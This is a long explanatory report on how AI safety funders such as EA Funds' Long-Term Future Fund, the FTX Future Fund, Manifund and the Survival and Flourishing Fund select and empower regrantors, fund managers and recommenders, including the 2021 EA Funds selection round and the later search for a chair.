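# How AI safety regrantors, fund managers and recommenders are chosen

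## Regrantors, fund managers and recommenders: what each role is given to decide

Some funders of AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, let people outside their full-time staff decide where part of their money goes. These people usually have other jobs, such as doing research, running organisations, forecasting or writing. They are called fund managers, regrantors or recommenders, depending on the programme, and each role has different powers. Each of these funders has to decide whom to choose and how much money each person should control.

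EA Funds, the FTX Future Fund, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have worked this way. They belong to, or draw heavily on, effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

### The four funders

EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), pools donations in four funds for different causes. Its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, according to EA Funds, and in its last years spent mostly on AI risk. The managers closed it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin heads full-time. The old managers kept control of up to three quarters of the roughly $3.7 million that remained.

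The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund said in its launch announcement that it had invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its leading staff resigned and the fund began to wind down when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, according to Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign*.

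Austin Chen, a founder of the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, set up Manifund in 2023 as a website where people post projects publicly and donors fund them. By mid-2026 its regrantors had directed $5.1 million through 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give* (2026). The regranting programme depends on new donations each year, and Manifund's staff asked for at least $2 million to fund the next cohort in *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

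SFF has organised grant rounds since 2019 for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as a second funder in 2026. Twelve recommenders took part in that year's main round, which produced recommendations of $63.13 million across 115 grants, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) recorded on 1 November. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that grew out of SFF's procedure. Its fifteen part-time evaluators do much the same job as SFF's recommenders, but for several funders at once.

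### What each person decides

A fund manager sits on a committee at EA Funds, evaluates applications and votes on grants from a shared pool. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the LTFF, wrote in a comment on Manifund's 2023 launch post that LTFF managers scored each proposal and funded those whose average score reached a certain level.

A regrantor has their own budget and can recommend grants from it without first persuading a committee, though the funder screens the recommendations. The Future Fund called this a discretionary budget. Its regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, handle all communication with recipients and answer for the quality of the work. The fund's staff reviewed each recommendation and paid the recipient, but provided little other support.

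A recommender evaluates applicants but has no budget or vote. SFF invites recommenders for a grant round, in which they read applications, estimate how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and revise those estimates in discussion. Software then turns the estimates into grants, based on how much the funder chooses to defer to each recommender. SFF calls this the S-Process.

| | Fund manager (LTFF) | Regrantor (FTX Future Fund) | Regrantor (Manifund) | Recommender (SFF) |
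|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone? | No; the committee averages scores | Yes | Yes | Estimates individually, after discussion; software combines the results |
| Budget | Shared pool | Personal; typically $250,000 to a few million dollars | Personal; $50,000 to $400,000 in 2023 | None; the money stays with the funder |
| Who can refuse a grant | Fellow managers; CEA, after legal and other checks | Future Fund staff | Manifund staff | The funder; in 2026 also the company that runs the rounds |
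| Length of appointment | No fixed term; guest managers serve one or a few rounds | Budget expired after six months | One programme at a time; the first ran for up to six months | One grant round |
| Pay | Part-time work; the closing notice gives no rate | Yes, by quality and volume of grants | None in 2023 | SFF's account of the S-Process gives no rate |

The right to refuse a grant matters more in some programmes than in others. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to its regrantors, and its staff mainly check that a grant is legal and fits the charity's mission. The Future Fund screened for conflicts of interest and for downside risk, the chance that a project does harm, and was also less willing to approve money for organisations that EA funders already routinely supported. At EA Funds, CEA staff review fund managers' recommendations, including for legal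 compliance, under the arrangement EA Funds announced when it merged into CEA. Parikh's account of the LTFF suggests that such a review also affects which grants fund managers consider in the first place. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took so much time and created so much legal risk that he adjusted what he would consider to what CEA could handle.

Funders have the final say over every recommendation, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells applicants. The chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which administers the rounds, also acknowledged that in the 2026 round the company had not processed some applications that recommenders wanted to fund.

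Funders have no settled way to pay regrantors. Chen told Gooen that Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers because he did not know whether to pay them by the grant, by the hour or by commission, and because he suspected the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives. Paying regrantors partly by volume does give them a reason to spend. Gooen thought regrantors should be paid as the sums grew, since some people could not otherwise afford to do the work. Lightcone Commons has since chosen commission, adding 2 per cent to grants to pay its evaluators.

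A single organisation can also combine these roles. Besides its recommenders, SFF has around 40 "Speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants between rounds. They are close to regrantors in the sense used above, although SFF does not use the word.

### Why funders delegate

The Future Fund's staff wrote in their launch post that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. They wanted regrantors who could support people in their own networks, or who knew of a specific problem in their own field that a prize might solve. Manifund's staff argue from diminishing returns. One grantmaker's contacts, location and expertise limit which opportunities they find, while many people come across a few good ones through work or friends. The staff conclude that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000.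 The possible grants that reach someone this way are their dealflow. EA Funds argues that donors without dealflow tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs the money.

Speed is another reason. Announcing its 2025 programme, Manifund (2025) promised that money could reach a recipient's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. The Transformative AI Fund tells applicants to expect a response in six to eight weeks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Manifund's starts after the regrantor has decided, but a regrantor saves the time a committee needs to assign, score and discuss an application.

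Full-time grantmakers are also scarce. Manifund's staff observe that anyone who knows AI safety well enough to give money away could also work on the problem directly, so hiring that person full time deprives the field of that work. A part-time budget lets them keep their job. Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking suits good judgement. He argues that people who only make grants spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and so find it hard to form a conviction about an important idea that others overlook. The LTFF therefore relied on managers who spent most of their week on the kind of work they were funding.

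EA Funds has since moved the other way. Its director, Loïc Watine, wrote in an update that each fund needs dedicated full-time leadership, though he still valued part-time managers for their expertise and connections. EA Funds relies on the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised far more money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head. That is one fund in a different cause, and growth in donations is weak evidence that the grants were better chosen. The two positions also conflict less than they first seem to, because Watine is mostly concerned with leadership, strategy and fundraising, while Parikh is concerned with whose judgement decides the grant. Manifund also has a stake in the question, since it asks donors to pay for the part-time grantmakers it argues for.

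### Why the choice of person matters

Once a funder has delegated, its grants can only be as good as the judgement of the people it appointed, and this matters most where one person can approve a grant alone. If a committee of five averages its scores, a manager who overrates a project by five points raises the average by only one point, and the project may still be rejected. When a regrantor makes the same mistake, there are no other scores to offset it, and the funder's screening will probably not catch it, because a poor grant can be legal and harmless.

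Manifund's staff accept this risk because they think committees talk themselves out of speculative grants, and that a person solely responsible for a grant will take more chances. They also say that choosing who gets a budget is the most important decision they and their donors make.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) falls somewhere in between. It designed the S-Process to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone mildly likes (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Of that sum, $1,561,000 came through the three recommenders of the Freedom Track, a specialised panel, and only $46,000 through the six recommenders of the Main Track. The institute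 might have received very little if the Freedom Track had had three different recommenders.

### Conflicts of interest and counterfactual impact

The closeness that gives a grantmaker local knowledge also produces conflicts of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when a tie of money, friendship, family or work to someone who stands to gain could sway a decision they make for the funder. When the LTFF closed, for example, Parikh and Habryka planned to send much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had started and where both would evaluate applications. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution, so that neither the platform nor its evaluators would earn anything from it. A reader approved, but replied that fees were the lesser problem because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people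 handing out the money.

Appointing regrantors can also involve a conflict of interest. In 2023 Chen gave budgets of $50,000 each to himself and his wife, Rachel Weinberg, who was building Manifund's website. An anonymous commenter objected that she had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that they both needed to use the site as regrantors do to improve it, and that he had told the main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that the decision looked bad but thought it was right.

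Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a regrantor gives $20,000 to a research group that a large foundation would otherwise have given the same sum. The group is no better off, and the foundation simply has $20,000 left for something else. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave money both to MATS, an established training programme, and to researchers he mentored there. Manifund's staff were more excited about his support for the researchers, because they had less funding than MATS and were less visible to other donors.

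The same reasoning applies to the choice of regrantors. A new budget adds less if its holder can already get a large foundation to fund their ideas, and the Future Fund leaned towards people without easy access to money. This preference makes it harder to choose experienced regrantors, because the people with the longest records as grantmakers tend to have funds already.

### Four steps in choosing a grantmaker

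A funder that wants to delegate first has to find candidates. It can ask its contacts, take nominations or open a public form, and the Future Fund did all three. Before the 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published a post asking readers to suggest possible recommenders or networks in which to search for them.

The funder then screens candidates, which it can do by reputation, interview, past grants or a work test. In a work test, the candidate does a sample of the job, such as evaluating an application, and the funder grades the result. Manifund's staff look for candidates with good taste in projects and people, and at least five hours a month to spare.

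The organisation that runs a programme does not always make the appointments. In Manifund's first round, an anonymous donor nominated the regrantors who received $400,000, while Manifund's staff chose those who received $50,000. At SFF, the funders agree on the recommenders for each round.

Last, the funder decides how much money each person directs. An LTFF manager had a vote over a common pool. A regrantor has a stated budget, which Manifund may raise after seeing some of their grants. A recommender's influence depends on how far a funder defers to their estimates. The timing of this decision affects all the others. A regrantor's first budget is set before their first grant, so the funder must rely on what it learned in screening. SFF's funder adjusts how far to defer to each recommender during the round, after seeing their estimates, so it can invite someone whose judgement it is still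 unsure of.

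## How EA Funds appointed fund managers up to 2021

For its first four years, EA Funds had no fixed procedure for choosing fund managers. CEA picked the first managers in 2017 from the staff of one foundation, and later filled places mostly by agreement among people already involved. The first full selection round, with application forms, work tests and an appointing committee, ran from December 2020 to February 2021. The organisers kept the round private and publicly explained why, though some readers disagreed.

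### From one manager to a committee

When CEA launched EA Funds in February 2017, each of the four funds had a single manager. All the managers worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy as programme officers, the staff who choose grants, according to Kerry Vaughan's *EA Funds beta launch* (2017). Nick Beckstead managed both the fund for the long-term future and the fund for building the EA movement. CEA disclosed in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) that he was also one of its trustees and that it could receive money from the movement-building fund.

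CEA did not yet know how much people would donate, and Vaughan worried that a skilled manager with only a small pool to allocate might spend more time on it than the amount justified. An Open Philanthropy programme officer already had to study the field, and could allocate a small sum with little extra work. Open Philanthropy's involvement also set a minimum standard. A manager who found nothing better could give to a group that Open Philanthropy already supported. This would free the foundation's money for other grants, and so do about as much good as the last dollar the foundation spent. CEA also found that many of its ideal candidates already worked at Open Philanthropy.

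Vaughan acknowledged that this choice concentrated control of money among a few people and could narrow the range of views guiding how it was spent. If the project continued after a three-month trial, CEA would aim for programme officers to make up no more than half of the fund managers. It also published a short form that anyone could use to suggest a manager.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's update *EA Funds* (2018) announced that Beckstead would step down. He explained in it that he had expected to use the fund for grants he could not make through Open Philanthropy, but had found fewer of these than he expected and thought extra time was better spent on his main job. He thought his successors should be people who could not make most of their grants by other means, and for whom the fund would be worth real attention.

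CEA had begun looking for successors in late May 2018. It wanted people who were widely respected in the EA community, had some experience of funding relevant organisations, and had time to make grants about twice a year or more. It had also become uneasy about drawing all its managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and decided to try committees.

CEA also had a more radical idea, which was still at an early stage. Less-tested grantmakers with useful contacts or unusual views would each run a "junior fund", and CEA would probably hold a public contest for the positions. A fund would continue only if it raised a minimum sum in donations within twelve months, so donors would have done much of the selecting. When EA Funds held its first full round two years later, it instead chose a private process run by insiders.

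The long-term fund got its committee in October 2018. Matt Fallshaw, the first chair, chose the other four members in consultation with a CEA staff member. He said he looked for intelligence, knowledge, and connections to both advisers and likely recipients. When a reader asked which of the five could judge a research proposal, Fallshaw answered that they would consult experts where they lacked knowledge.

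The Animal Welfare Fund's chair, Lewis Bollard, instead gave two places on the fund to the charity Animal Charity Evaluators and let it decide whom to send. He wanted a wider range of views than he would have picked himself. But he soon decided he should have chosen the two people individually, because donors might think the fund reflected the charity's official positions.

In 2019 the committee chairs and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) agreed on new appointments after consulting committee members and outside advisers, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*. The long-term fund gained no new members that year. Fallshaw left, and Matt Wage, who was already a member, became chair. One of the new members of the other funds, Peter McIntyre, worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that was then legally part of CEA. Because his fund could make grants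 to both organisations, he was to take no part in proposing or approving grants to either.

In 2020 the LTFF recruited for a particular kind of expertise for the first time. A member had left early in the year, and the fund wanted people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research to evaluate a growing number of applications in those areas. It appointed Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, according to *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020).

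### Why EA Funds wanted a formal round

In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021), Jonas Vollmer, then the executive director of EA Funds, and Sam Deere called the earlier practice of appointing managers "somewhat ad hoc". Until then, no manager had had a defined term.

The pressing problem in 2020 was that the managers had too little time. The November grant round drew a record number of applications, more than they could consider, and several managers expected to leave soon for other projects.

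Vollmer and Deere also wanted fixed terms so that EA Funds could periodically review each manager's performance and bring in new people. They wanted a clear procedure to give donors a reason to trust EA Funds' choices, and clear expectations to make managers more comfortable voicing opinions that colleagues at EA Funds or CEA did not share. EA Funds saw a benefit in appointing people who did not already control money, unlike rich donors or programme officers at large foundations. It also wanted to do more active grantmaking, in which a manager helps to start a project or offers an existing one more money instead of waiting for applications.

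### The round of December 2020 to February 2021

The round covered the three funds run by committees: the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the EA movement itself. GiveWell's staff continued to run the global health fund.

EA Funds first asked its existing managers, trustees and other advisers to nominate candidates, and sent those candidates a job description and an application form. Candidates could then nominate people from their own networks. Sixty-six new people applied across the three funds. Some serving managers also reapplied, so a manager could nominate candidates for the same committee they were seeking to rejoin.

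Each applicant then did work tests. They evaluated a grant and wrote a document on their ideas for active grantmaking, and anyone who wanted to chair a fund also described their strategy for it. Applicants could instead submit relevant earlier work, such as a test from an application to Open Philanthropy. This saved time for busy people but made grades harder to compare, because applicants were not all doing the same task. In most cases two or more reviewers graded each piece without knowing who had written it.

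EA Funds used interviews, references and internal discussion to resolve remaining doubts. Beckstead, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Vollmer then made the appointments as a committee representing CEA's trustees and the management of EA Funds. Beckstead, who had run the long-term fund alone until 2018, therefore helped choose its next managers.

Vollmer and Deere wrote that committee members stepped aside from some discussions and decisions under a conflict-of-interest policy. When a reader asked whether the policy was public, Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks, but did not post a draft until the reader asked again in January 2022. Under that draft, managers disclose any conflict of interest, which can include sharing a home, and by default stay out of the discussion and the vote. The detailed rules and examples all concern grants, not the choice of fund managers. Outsiders therefore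 had little basis for judging what kind of tie had led a committee member to step aside, or whether someone had failed to step aside when they should have.

The new managers received two-year terms and could then reapply. The first grant round, in March and April 2021, was a probationary period in which EA Funds could observe their skills and how well they worked with colleagues.

The search produced no new permanent manager for the LTFF. The committee appointed Bergal as chair alongside Gleave and Oliver Habryka, all of whom had already served on the fund. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that there were five managers when she joined in June 2020, so the permanent team had shrunk while EA Funds was trying to increase its capacity. Vollmer and Deere said they would appoint more managers in the coming months. They did not break down the 66 applications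 by fund. The LTFF may have had few applicants, or several good ones who could not offer enough time.

Bergal's appointment also fit poorly with the aim of finding people without access to a large foundation's money, since she had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds had considered this and expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

### What the committee had to weigh

The committee found it hard to decide how much weight to give references relative to work tests. A good candidate may do badly on a test because they have an off day or have never done that kind of task. References risk creating what Vollmer and Deere described as an echo chamber, because people vouch for those who think as they do. The committee settled on a compromise, though the two organisers said they were not sure it was right.

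In a private round, combining a work test with references favours references more than it seems to. Personal recommendations had already decided who received an application form, so when the committee consulted references at the end, it was using people's opinions of the candidates a second time, while the work test counted only once.

More experienced candidates could typically offer fewer hours. EA Funds could do little about this while managers did the job part-time alongside their main work. Managers had previously been volunteers, but Bergal told a reader that they could now choose to be paid $40 an hour as contractors. The pay probably helped some people, but it was unlikely to free many hours for anyone with a senior job elsewhere.

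The two main work tests covered grant evaluation and ideas for new projects, and some candidates did excellently on one but below average on the other. The committee gave slightly more weight to grant evaluation, and EA Funds planned to involve the candidates with the best project ideas in some other way. The round also raised the question of which funds should exist. EA Funds mostly postponed that discussion, but told some candidates that it might want them for a future fund.

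The committee also considered the mix of people on each team. The Infrastructure Fund wanted a balance between longtermists, who prioritize effects on the far future, and people who prioritize present-day problems, but it received many more strong applications from longtermists. A reader worried that everyone connected with the fund seemed to be a longtermist, although it funded the growth of the whole movement. Vollmer agreed more variety would be useful and said EA Funds had approached further candidates, but he still intended to appoint people mostly on their performance in the selection process. The imbalance could reflect the movement as a whole, or it could have come from searching by nomination, because people tend to know others who share their interests.

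The LTFF's managers mostly knew about AI and broad questions of long-term strategy. EA Funds considered adding specialists in other risks to humanity's future, but the fund received relatively few applications in those areas, so EA Funds leaned towards generalists who would ask outsiders for advice. One reader thought the fund should always have at least one manager who spent at least half their effort on long-term problems other than AI, and Vollmer said he personally agreed.

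### The case for a private round

Vollmer and Deere defended the private process by citing trust, connections and cost. Fund managers control large sums and see sensitive information about applicants, so EA Funds wanted to judge their trustworthiness from a track record. EA Funds thought this would be considerably harder with someone whom neither its staff nor their informal advisers knew.

The two organisers also believed that managers with large networks do substantially better. They did not explain why, but a well-connected manager hears about more funding opportunities and can more easily find someone who knows a grant applicant. EA Funds was not moving into new fields, so it expected to hear of the strongest and best-connected candidates through its own extended network. It also thought a public round would take more effort from both staff and candidates, and that most candidates would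 gain nothing from it.

The argument from trust is a good reason to vet people carefully before giving them money to allocate, but a weaker reason to stop strangers from applying. EA Funds could have let anyone take a work test, then closely checked the backgrounds of the few who did best. Vetting each of them would have taken more work than vetting a friend of a trustee, but only a handful of people would have needed it.

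The argument from connections depends on whom a manager knows, since someone who knows the same people as the existing managers will mostly hear of the same projects. CEA had moved to committees in 2018 partly because several managers would reach further into the community than one. By that reasoning, a candidate might be valuable because nobody at EA Funds knew them, provided they were well connected elsewhere.

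### Did recommended applicants really do better?

Applicants recommended directly to EA Funds did "substantially better", on average, on the anonymised work tests than applicants who came through other candidates or community members. Vollmer and Deere took this as a sign that their networks had led them to the strongest people.

The anonymity makes the evidence more persuasive, because a reviewer who does not know the author cannot raise a grade out of respect for whoever recommended them. But the two organisers did not publish the size of each group, the gap between the averages or how much individual scores varied. There were only 66 new applicants, so if one group was small, a few very good or very bad tests could account for much of the difference. The organisers also did not say which tests they compared or how they treated people who submitted old work.

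Even if the gap was large and real, it was between two groups inside the network, one known to EA Funds' own contacts and the other known to people a step further away. Nobody else took the tests, so the comparison cannot show how applicants to a public round would have done. They might have been weaker still, if quality keeps falling with distance from the centre of the network. But the people one step away may have been weaker because candidates passed the form to friends without much thought, and strangers who answered an advertisement might have been quite different.

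When there are only a few places, the number of excellent candidates matters to the committee, not the average score. For example, 40 directly recommended applicants might average 60, and 400 members of the public might average 50. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 2.7 of the recommended applicants would be expected to score above 75, against about 2.5 members of the public. An open round could then nearly double the number of outstanding candidates, even though its typical applicant was much worse. The real objection to an open round would be the work of grading 400 more tests.

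Reviewers and nominators may also have had similar ideas about what makes a good grant, and hiding applicants' names doesn't correct for that. If an applicant learned to reason about grants from the same people and discussions as the reviewer, their evaluation may look better to the reviewer for that reason alone. The scores measured how well applicants performed by EA Funds' standards, and EA Funds had not yet seen whether the high scorers went on to make better grants.

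Some people close to EA Funds had doubts about recruiting this way. One reader of the announcement felt that EA organisations ran slightly too many private hiring rounds compared with public ones, though he did not much trust this feeling and found Vollmer's reasoning fairly sound. He said he had formed this view after organisations began approaching him in private rounds, so he was not complaining about being left out.

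A former LTFF manager went further in a 2023 comment on Bergal's *Reflections*. She thought the fund had been recruiting from "too narrow of a pool" and that a fair number of people could do the job well, especially with more time and support. She had decided not to return to the fund partly because she had become sceptical of money moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. She added that she had never hired for these roles and could be wrong.

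### Guest fund managers

EA Funds also began to appoint guest fund managers for one or more grant rounds, choosing them in much the same way as permanent managers. The first guests, who joined for March and April 2021, were Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger at the LTFF and Ben Kuhn at the Infrastructure Fund.

EA Funds wanted guests to bring in different viewpoints and become advisers it could consult later. It also hoped that more people in the community would learn to make grants. The most important benefit for choosing permanent managers was that EA Funds could try out promising people with less experience. A guest works on real applications for weeks, rather than on a single example for a few hours as in a work test, so the permanent managers can see whether the guest meets deadlines, changes their mind when they should and explains their reasoning to colleagues.

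Guest appointments gave less-tested people a chance to show what they could do, which was part of what CEA had wanted from junior funds in 2018. But guests had to impress the permanent managers, rather than the donors a junior fund would have depended on.

Trying people out in this way takes time, because the chair and staff had to evaluate and train each guest, and other managers had to check a guest's recommendations more thoroughly before making a decision. Bergal (2021) wrote in the *Long-Term Future Fund* report for May that the LTFF had guests work "under close supervision". This supervision reduces the risk of a bad grant, but a fund short of time must first spend some of it on newcomers.

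Donors and applicants would also know less about who was making decisions. EA Funds planned to name guests only in its reports after each round, rather than keep an up-to-date list on its website. When a reader asked why the guests' names were secret, Habryka, who was on the committee with three of them, replied that he did not know either. Vollmer published the names the same day. He said that nobody had meant to hide them and that EA Funds had only wanted to avoid having to update a list.

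At least one of the first three LTFF guests, Hubinger, later became a permanent manager, though he had left by 2023. Bergal said the fund was still using guests then. One case is little evidence of how well a trial round predicts later performance, but it shows that a guest appointment could lead to a permanent one. The way EA Funds found guests therefore also affected who might later become a permanent manager.

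### The argument over a public form

Brian Tan, a reader active in the EA community, thought a private process was sensible for permanent managers but asked whether EA Funds would take public applications from guest managers. He wrote that quite a few people might suit the role but not know anyone who could nominate them, and that even a form for expressing interest would help.

Vollmer replied that a useful form would need quite a few questions. If 200 people each spent an hour on it, they would use 200 hours in total. EA Funds might appoint five guests, who would each work for about 50 hours, or 250 hours altogether. He thought it was probably not worth using 200 hours of other people's time to improve the use of 250, especially as staff would also have to read the forms. He preferred to put any extra effort into collecting more recommendations.

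Tan answered that the first form needed to take only ten minutes. EA Funds could then invite the best 10 to 30 people to fill in the hour-long one. With Vollmer's figure of 200 applicants, people would spend about 33 hours on the short forms and 10 to 30 hours on the long ones, or 43 to 63 hours in total instead of 200. Staff would still have to spend about 17 hours sorting the short forms, at five minutes each.

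Tan, using himself as an example, put his chance of being as good as the guests EA Funds was likely to appoint at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. He would gladly have spent an hour applying at those odds, partly to learn whether he was suited to grantmaking. He guessed that about ten others were in his position and that a couple of them could be a good fit. His example also weakens Vollmer's calculation, in which every hour spent by an unsuccessful applicant is a loss. Some applicants would learn something from applying, and anyone who thought it was not worth their time could choose not to apply.

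Comparing only hours also leaves out the money that guests help to allocate. The LTFF expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, according to Bergal. If guests shaped $500,000 of grants, and a wider search made those grants 5 per cent better, the gain would be worth $25,000, or $125 for each of Vollmer's 200 hours. These figures are illustrative, and the permanent managers' close checking of guests' work would reduce the gain. But whether a public search would be worth the time seems to depend mostly on how much better the guests it found would be. EA Funds had no evidence about that because it had never tried one.

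Vollmer accepted that a short form could be a good idea if EA Funds first found a faster and more reliable way to screen applications. He also told Tan that the existing process would definitely include people as well connected as Tan. Vollmer knew some of Tan's work and thought that some of the informal advisers had spoken to him. But this did not help people whom neither Vollmer nor his advisers had come across. Tan's own proposal might not have helped them much either. He suggested inviting the applicants with the most reputable backgrounds to complete the longer form, and a ten-minute form with no work test would provide little other information for choosing between them.

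## How the Long-Term Future Fund has recruited since 2021

After the 2021 round, the LTFF added managers gradually, but many soon left to focus on other work. In 2023 it publicly advertised for a full-time chair but apparently never appointed one. In 2026 CEA began another public search, this time for someone to lead a new version of the fund. That search led to a salaried head, but the old managers left and the LTFF closed.

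### Hiring under Asya Bergal

Bergal became chair in February 2021 and stepped down in 2023. While she was chair, Gleave left, and Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan joined as permanent managers and later left too. Linchuan Zhang joined and was still at the fund when Bergal stepped down. Bergal wrote that managers generally left because they wanted to prioritize their other work.

The number of applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and by 2023 most applications went to only one manager, with Bergal checking the result. Each appointment therefore mattered more than it would have if the whole committee had assessed every application.

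New managers also took up much of the chair's time. Bergal estimated that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had served. If that were exact, she would have spent four times as long on an application handled by someone three months into the job as on one handled by someone a year in. Managers who left quickly did so just as they were beginning to need less help.

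Bergal, the LTFF's chief recruiter, had particular trouble finding managers who knew technical AI alignment, the research into making AI systems act as people intend. The fund's model depended on persuading good researchers to give up some of their time, but Bergal doubted that they should take on grantmaking as well, though others on the fund disagreed. She thought her doubt was part of the difficulty because it made her less convincing when she tried to recruit them.

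When Bergal announced her departure, she publicly linked to a form for anyone interested in becoming a fund manager. In 2021, Vollmer had decided against a similar form for guest managers. EA Funds does not appear to have published how many people responded or whether it appointed any of them.

Kagan argued in reply to Bergal that the fund should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. In her experience, managers were often extremely busy and had little training or guidance, but held a fair amount of power. Bergal mentioned a more drastic option, turning the LTFF into a collection of independent regrantors, but left that for her successor to consider.

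### Did EA Funds repeat the 2021 round?

In 2021, EA Funds said it would run a similar appointment process when the managers' two-year terms ended. There appears to be no public record that it did. Bergal wrote a history of the fund after the terms should have ended. It covers hiring, guest managers and departures but doesn't mention a second appointment process. Habryka, who received a two-year term in 2021, was still a manager when the fund closed in 2026.

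The fixed terms were meant to let newcomers compete for his place. EA Funds may have reviewed him privately, but a private review would not have given newcomers that chance.

The team had changed a good deal anyway. On an undated team page, probably from about 2024, EA Funds listed Habryka as a manager and Bergal as an adviser, and no longer listed Gleave. Daniel Eth, one of the first guest managers in 2021, had become an ordinary fund manager. Newer members included Lawrence Chan of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy. EA Funds does not seem to have explained how it chose them.

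### The search for a full-time chair

The Long-Term Future Fund opened its search for a new chair in October 2023 with an advertisement by Zhang, which listed the problems the chair would have to fix. The fund's managers disagreed about strategy, including how much to focus on AI and whether to oppose the interests of the large AI companies more directly. Half of applicants waited more than 28 days for an answer, and some waited much longer. The fund also had little contact with donors and rarely had time to help the people it funded.

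The chair would set the fund's strategy, raise money, evaluate grants, manage the other fund managers and settle disputes between them. They would also create hiring procedures and guard against managers using the fund's resources for personal gain. Zhang guessed that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year, partly through better decisions and partly by attracting new donors. He gave no calculation. The low end of his estimate is about twice the highest advertised salary, $240,000.

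Zhang wanted a chair who had led a significant project and had a fairly deep understanding of AI alignment or another emerging science, for example from three or more years of research. The chair also needed integrity, reliability and a reputation for good judgement among people the candidate respected. Grantmaking experience and a strong network were only "nice-to-haves". In 2021, by contrast, EA Funds had defended its private search by arguing that well-connected managers did substantially better.

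Zhang also discouraged anyone below the 30th percentile for conscientiousness on a common personality test from applying. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on whom people compare themselves with. They had scored at the third percentile while working as a grantmaker and running retreats for 50 people. Zhang replied that he had been thinking of his own weakness, since he was often late for meetings and thought this would make him a poor chair.

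Anyone could apply, and the form took up to an hour. Vollmer had considered an hour per applicant too long when the fund needed guests for about 50 hours each, but an hour is easier to justify for a job of roughly 2,000 hours a year. The fund planned to offer interviews and paid trial tasks to about 30 people. The person it chose would then chair the fund for three months before receiving a permanent offer. This trial would have shown how a candidate handled colleagues and donors, which a written test cannot do, but people would have had to leave secure jobs for an uncertain one.

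### The dispute over location

The fund strongly preferred a chair who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, though it would seriously consider remote candidates and expected to sponsor visas for people willing to move. One reader worried that this preference would reinforce the concentration of funding in the Bay Area. The timing seemed especially bad to them because EA Funds was supposed to be separating further from Open Philanthropy.

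Parikh replied that the other full-time staff and many of the fund managers worked in Berkeley and found working in person very useful. If the new chair could not move to the Bay Area, the staff might move to be near the chair. He added that the area had an unusually high density of people working on AI safety, and probably more of the fund's grantees than any other place of similar size, though nowhere near a majority. He thought his regular trips to Britain and Boston helped reduce the problem, but he had no great solution beyond what the fund already did.

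Zhang also argued that longtermists were doing too little fundraising in the Bay Area, but admitted that this was still theoretical. Almost all of his own calls with donors had been online, and he would not want a chair to move there just to raise money until someone had shown that it worked.

These replies explain why a local chair would be convenient, but the reader's worry remains. A chair who lives among existing grantees and other funders will most easily hear about projects from them. The LTFF's open application form let people elsewhere ask for money without an introduction, but it gave them no comparable say in the fund's strategy, which the chair would lead.

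### How the search ended

By 21 November 2023 the fund had evaluated a first batch of applications and moved many candidates to the next stage. The vacancy also appeared on EA Funds' *Open Positions* page. A profile of the LTFF on Manifund described Parikh as the fund's temporary manager while it looked for a chair.

About two years after the advertisement, a reader asked what had happened and guessed that the fund had decided not to hire anyone. Nobody appears to have answered publicly. Parikh was still leading the LTFF when it closed in August 2026, so the fund seems not to have appointed anyone.

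EA Funds has not explained why. The job required technical knowledge, fundraising, management and grant evaluation, and few people are likely to be good at all four. Many people with the technical knowledge could also have done AI safety research full-time, and competition from such work had already made it hard to recruit part-time managers.

### CEA searches for a head

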